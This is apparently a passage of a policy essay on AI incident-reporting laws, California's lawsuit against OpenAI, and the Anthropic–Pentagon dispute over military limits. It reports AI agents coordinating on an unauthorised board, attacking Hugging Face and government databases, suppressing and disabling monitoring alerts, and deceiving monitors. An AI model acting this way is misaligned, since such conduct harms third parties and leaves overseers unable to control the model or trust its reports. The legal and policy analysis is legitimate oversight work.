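California's government took a similar view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Both judgements came before OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports on 26 August. The reports described about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joining the attack. Hundreds of agents coordinating without their developer's knowledge is better evidence of a growing catastrophic risk than one agent cheating on a test. The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger in September than in July, though still open to dispute.

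If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have met the deadline comfortably by sending the state what it told the public. Counting from 20 July, California's 15 days would have ended on 4 August. Even New York's law, which was not yet in force, would have given the company until 23 July. The state now alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks before the attack. Under New York's standard of reasonable belief, those signs might have started the reporting period earlier.

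OpenAI might also have broken its own framework. The 2025 version required safeguards before release for models with "high" capabilities, but required them during development only for models with "critical" capabilities. If the models in the July test had only "high" capabilities, OpenAI could have lost control of hundreds of agents without violating that requirement.

European law is also unclear. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents involving those models and to address risks that come from development as well as use. But it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The July test involved an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity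 breaches involving a model, with an initial report due within five days. OpenAI had signed the code, so it had a better reason to report to the EU than to California.

Most of what the public learned came from disclosures that American law had not clearly required. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face could have disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it, but might not have been able to say whose agent it was.

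### The other breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in early September. Meta also reported a breakout. None of the incidents disclosed in July triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the law it once fought*.

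Anthropic disclosed the incidents up to three months after the tests in which they occurred. Even if the incidents had been reportable, the disclosure would not necessarily have been late, because every American reporting deadline depends on what the developer has discovered or has reason to believe. A company with poor monitoring may have less to report because it discovers less. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal risks but sets no minimum standard of monitoring.

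California's attorney general has since alleged that OpenAI's agents entered government databases that held sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An intrusion like this could expose thousands of patients without meeting any of the American definitions, because a loss of privacy is neither a bodily injury nor a billion dollars in property damage. Data protection laws usually require the organisation that held the records to notify the victims, but that organisation may not know that an AI developer's test caused the breach.

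SB 53 better fits a later disclosure from early October, when OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, their conduct would meet most of the fourth definition, but it would still have to be determined how much it increased the risk of catastrophe.

Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers developers a confidential channel for reports. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without company names. Some secrecy is sensible because a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, but it also means the public may learn less from a mandatory report than from a voluntary blog post.

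An incident report may also give officials little useful information. A developer must state the date, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, and must include a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how quickly the company detected the breach, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how it plans to restart testing safely. They recommend requiring reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody has been harmed. They also want regulators to be able to update the rules and investigate.

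### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances.

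Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

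OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations.

The deception claim is probably easier to prove than the nuisance claim. California only has to compare OpenAI's assurances with what its staff did, the same kind of evidence the FTC uses. Public nuisance law covers conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. The attack on Hugging Face harmed one company most directly, so to show a danger to the public, Bonta will have to rely on the other incidents and on what might happen next.

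The complaint is in some tension with the state's earlier position on reporting. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an accusation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". That is close to SB 53's fourth kind of incident, but the emergency office had decided in August that the attack did not meet that definition.

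Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total is only $200,000. But California courts can count the people a company misled instead. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the practices he calls risky, and has asked the judge to order changes. An order requiring OpenAI to secure and monitor its tests would go further than anything in SB 53, because a judge would set the requirement and could punish the company for ignoring it.

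The lawsuit could also discourage openness. Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from OpenAI and the investigators it let in, and the state is now using some of that information against the company. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A broader duty to report would reduce this problem, because less candid companies would have to disclose their incidents too.

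At least eight other states have sued OpenAI, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users, especially children.

### The federal and European inquiries

The FTC has also opened an industry-wide investigation, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the breach cannot have prompted it. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts describes the investigation as an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives.

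The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the injury. The FTC could therefore act against reckless testing even if a company had never promised to test carefully, but it would have to show that the testing hurt consumers or was likely to.

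Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require safety measures and impose fines, including for refusing to answer or giving misleading information. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before these powers began. Providers already had a duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet punish those that ignored it.

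### Objections to the state laws

Industry groups opposed SB 53 before it passed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, wrote that developers would have to spend significant time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Loss of control over AI agents has now happened, but the catastrophes the law mainly concerns remain hypothetical.

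The cost is also small for the companies that bear most of it. Large developers have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and most published a framework before the law required one. Illinois' audits will add to their expenses, but probably little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz worried that SB 53 could strengthen the biggest companies (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). That concern is less convincing because the heaviest duties fall only on the biggest companies.

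Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a month after the Hugging Face breach. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that shut out competitors. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to read the proposal closely, but it does not show that the rule is bad. A duty to report breaches would do little to keep a new competitor out.

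The laws also risk becoming outdated. SB 53's definition of an incident did not clearly cover the first major case, less than seven months after the law took effect. A threshold based on computing power will become outdated too, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. California requires its technology department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature must then act on them. New York's approach is more flexible because its new office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, but a regulator can also use that flexibility to relax the rules.

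State agencies have little experience of frontier AI. California's reports go to an office best known for handling fires and earthquakes, and New York's go to a department that supervises banks and insurers. The New York department has some relevant experience, because financial companies already send it notices of cyber incidents within 72 hours. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the system, which could pay for specialists. But the federal government and the leading developers can usually offer these specialists better jobs.

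Sharing information could make up for some of this lack of expertise. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but its sharing clause does not mention developers' regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions puzzling, because these summaries may be the most relevant to national security.

The dispute over a patchwork of state laws has become the most important politically. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called differing state standards "cataclysmic" in 2025, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "emerging patchwork". But so far the three laws share their definitions and thresholds, and a developer can meet all their deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. It must still deal with three agencies and pay fees in two states.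 The patchwork would become a serious burden if dozens of states wrote their own definitions, or if one state required what another forbade.

### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a conflicting state law. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also let a developer meet its reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, once officials have approved one.

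Opponents of state regulation have tried to override the state laws without first creating such a standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a favourable court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), an October announcement from the California Attorney General's Office, lists three federal attempts to block state AI regulation, all of which Bonta had opposed.

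There is a good argument for a single national law. Models cross state borders instantly, and federal agencies know more about cyberattacks and weapons than any state does. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. Congress has not yet passed the FRONTIER Act.

According to Baker Botts, the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing". Its task force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, developers would be left with the White House accord, older consumer and liability laws, and EU requirements for models sold in Europe. For now, SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are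 due to take effect on 1 January.

### Military and national security uses

None of these laws does much to help a supplier like Anthropic restrain a government. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. A general-purpose model that is also sold to the public stays within the Act, so its provider must still assess its systemic risks, but the Act does not cover a targeting system that an army builds with the model.

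The American state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's framework therefore does not have to address the danger of the Pentagon lawfully using a model in an attack that kills hundreds of people. States have limited power over federal operations, so their legislators could not have done much more.

California goes further and suspends SB 53 wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a classified contract forbade a company to disclose an incident to outsiders, the company could argue that it had no duty to report it to the state. In that way, the federal government and the developer could set aside a statutory duty through a contract term that the public might never see.

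A developer could comply fully with all four laws while the Pentagon used its model to profile a million Americans from purchased data.

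## Who should set the limits: executives, agencies or legislatures

No statute clearly stops the Pentagon from profiling Americans with data it has bought. Throughout 2026, officials, developers, civil liberties groups and legal scholars argued about who should decide whether it may. Some of Anthropic's critics shared its worries about surveillance but thought a company should not set the limit.

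### Officials who answer to voters

In February, Emil Michael defended the Pentagon's position on democratic grounds. He said the department would not let any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). On this view, Congress writes the laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations and people comply. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon as saying, "We've always complied". In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, according to The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*. Common Dreams quotes him as promising that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

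The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, makes a more careful version of this argument. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company that sells to the military and markets itself as indispensable takes on responsibilities with that status. In this view, once military operations depend on the company's product, the government may treat any conditions on its use as a supply chain concern. Thayer adds that the people most accountable to Americans should define the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations."

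Dependence is a better argument than ideology, because a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work. But both limits were already in Anthropic's terms when the Pentagon came to depend on Claude, so the Pentagon can't fairly claim that the company trapped it. In November the institute also urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own warnings about frontier models (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Those warnings are a reason for public control of the technology, but also for listening when its developer says what it cannot safely do.

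Michael's account of democracy assumes that officials obey the law as Congress understood it. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) gives evidence that they sometimes do not. The civil liberties groups, which supported Anthropic in court, cite the NSA's warrantless wiretapping after September 2001 and the CIA's torture of prisoners. Justice Department lawyers secretly declared both programmes lawful, and the public saw their reasoning only years later.

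A third example is Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation. Officials secretly decided that virtually every American's call records were relevant because a small fraction might one day prove useful, and they collected the records for nearly a decade. Congressman James Sensenbrenner, one of the law's main drafters, later told a court that this went far beyond what a traditional subpoena would allow.

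It is also hard to challenge such a programme. According to the ACLU and CDT, the government argues that plaintiffs cannot show they were under surveillance or, if they can, that the case would expose state secrets. The groups picked the worst episodes, and judges on the secret surveillance court did approve the phone records programme. Still, voters cannot punish officials for a legal interpretation they have never heard of. The accountability argument is therefore fairly strong for a decision to go to war but weak for a classified memorandum on what surveillance is lawful.

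### Suppliers that refuse

Anthropic concedes much of the Pentagon's principle. Amodei accepted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose contractors who share its vision. A week later, he wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that the two limits concern "high-level usage areas".

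Banning a category of use is different from choosing targets, but the difference is less clear for an officer whose planned operation falls into the banned category. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, observes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then tell it which missions to fly. Anthropic's limit on weapons is closer to a manufacturer's warning that an aircraft is unsafe in certain conditions, which the manufacturer may know better than its customer. The limit on surveillance depends much more on values, though it also has a technical basis, because surveillance software makes mistakes. ACLU and CDT note that American police have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition systems misidentified them. But Anthropic mostly objects to surveillance that works, and an AI company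 has no special expertise in how much privacy citizens should have.

Supporters of Anthropic's right to refuse have different reasons. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig praised "a beautiful act of integrity and principle", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Catholic theologians told the D.C. Circuit that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, worry more about abuse of power and warned that the September ruling would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor", MeriTalk reports. Four trade associations argued that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding, technology companies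 will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk (TechNet, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026).

The broadest argument is about free speech. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) compares the values that Anthropic trains into Claude to a newspaper's editorial decisions. If the comparison holds, the government cannot order a developer to remove its safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic without adopting this argument.

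This argument could also protect developers from legislatures. FIRE et al. cite a law review article suggesting that requiring companies to train models on prescribed principles might be compelled speech. A statute requiring certain safeguards would face the same objection. One of the groups behind the brief, the Chamber of Progress, had opposed California's SB 53. People who want Congress to regulate how developers build models should therefore be wary of this defence of Anthropic. A law that restricts only what the Pentagon does with a model would avoid the problem, because it would not require a developer to say anything.

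The hardest question for this side is why an unelected executive should decide. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both limits but objects to a company setting them. He calls the practice "reverse regulation" because a private company is making rules for a public institution, and the public cannot vote the company out. To test the principle under different politics, Rozenshtein imagines a president in 2029 whose supplier, perhaps xAI, refuses to let its model support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who cheered Anthropic would presumably be furious at that refusal.

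A consistent defender of refusal can answer that xAI would be entitled to refuse and the president would be entitled to buy from someone else. Rozenshtein accepts this in principle, since neither side should be able to conscript the other. This arrangement works as long as there are several suppliers, but then a refusal restrains the government very little. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". If Anthropic were the only supplier, its refusal could stop the Pentagon, but leaving the decision to Anthropic would be much harder to justify.

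### A statute instead of a contract

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his case for legislation on 20 February, four days before Hegseth's ultimatum. He thought both sides had a point, but that a defence secretary and a chief executive should not set the rules by bargaining. A company's limit lasts only until it changes its mind or the government changes its supplier, and the next president can revoke an executive policy. Only a statute would survive all of these changes. Congress could decide which systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what suppliers must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon must disclose about their use.

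He also thinks the policy questions are harder than they look to people who distrust the current administration. Analysing public information with AI might help agencies find genuine threats, and autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties, including among civilians. He wants elected representatives to make these trade-offs because reasonable people disagree about them. After Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, Rozenshtein wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the threat had strengthened the case for Congress to set the limits. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy institute, reached a similar conclusion in Tech Policy Press. He also wanted the Pentagon to publish a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

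Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract". OpenAI's March amendments show the problem with it, because the only members of the public who influenced them were customers or staff. The company rewrote its surveillance terms after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, and Altman announced the new wording on social media. Tillipman also describes a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration that would extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian agencies and forbid AI systems to refuse a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. If the agency adopts the clause, the government will be using contracts to remove private limits well outside the military.

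Gantt argues that private limits are fragile and, worse, reduce the pressure for a law. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, he reasons, nobody would have protested and no committee would have held a hearing. The history partly supports him. The two limits were in Anthropic's terms for about two years without much public attention, and Senator Slotkin introduced her bill 18 days after Trump and Hegseth acted against the company. But there would have been no public fight without the limits, so Gantt is too quick to call them a substitute for legislation and not at all a step towards it.

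He is also too confident that Anthropic's stockholders will weaken the limits. He writes that fiduciary duty weighs against a costly ban once a company has public investors. But Anthropic's directors may lawfully accept a loss for the sake of its public benefit, and its founders control most stockholder votes. If the limits are dropped, it will more likely be because the founders changed their minds, as they did about pausing development.

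Congress, however, has not acted. Senator Mark Warner protested against the Pentagon's "bullying" in a press release and claimed that most Americans oppose unsupervised autonomous weapons and AI-facilitated surveillance (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic*, 2026). A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026) called the threats a "chilling abuse of government power". Both senators were in the minority, so they could do little more than object. Their party will control both chambers from January, but a president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

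Gantt responds to this objection by urging patience. In the 1970s a Senate investigation exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, people were outraged, and Congress passed FISA in 1978. But in 2008 Congress authorised much of the warrantless surveillance that newspapers had exposed and gave the telephone companies immunity. Officials also stretched the word "relevant" in a statute to cover everyone's phone calls. A new law would need to say whether surveillance includes analysing purchased data, and whether it covers Americans whose records turn up in a search for foreigners. It would also need to make the government publish its interpretations of the law and give somebody the right to challenge them in court.

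In the meantime, a supplier's limits may be the only ones available. Gantt thinks an illusion of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. That is a reason to be honest about how little a contract can do, but not much of a reason to abandon it. To make clear that its limits are temporary, a company could also write them to expire when a statute covers the same subject, as the 2023 White House pledges were meant to do.

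### Self-governance first, law later

Anthropic has asked for legislation. When the government made it disable its newest models in June 2026, the company said such limits belonged in "a statutory process", according to Gantt. But developers have often argued that detailed rules should wait. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend an earlier safety bill so that the state could not enforce detailed standards before harm occurred, because developers were still working out best practices. It preferred to make companies liable for the catastrophes they caused.

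SB 53 offers some evidence for this view, since its definition of a reportable incident did not clearly cover the first major breach. Early rules can also favour incumbents, although the state laws put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Companies can revise a voluntary framework within weeks.

But they can also lower it, and nothing requires anyone to move on to the second stage. More than three years after the White House pledges, Congress has not replaced them with a law. Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, considers the Pentagon dispute an inevitable result of how the industry operates (Munoz (2026), in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reveals Limits of AI Self-Regulation, Expert Says*).

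AI companies also influence whether laws pass at all. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, but AI companies and their investors have put far more into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political committee, with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It favours one national framework over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

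Brockman's contribution was personal, and OpenAI itself has called for national regulation. Someone can sincerely want a federal law and dislike state ones, but while no federal law exists, defeating the legislators who write state laws leaves developers with fewer duties. Anthropic's money also serves its own interests, since it could fairly easily comply with rules that resemble its existing practices. Legislators have good reason to get technical advice from people the developers do not pay.
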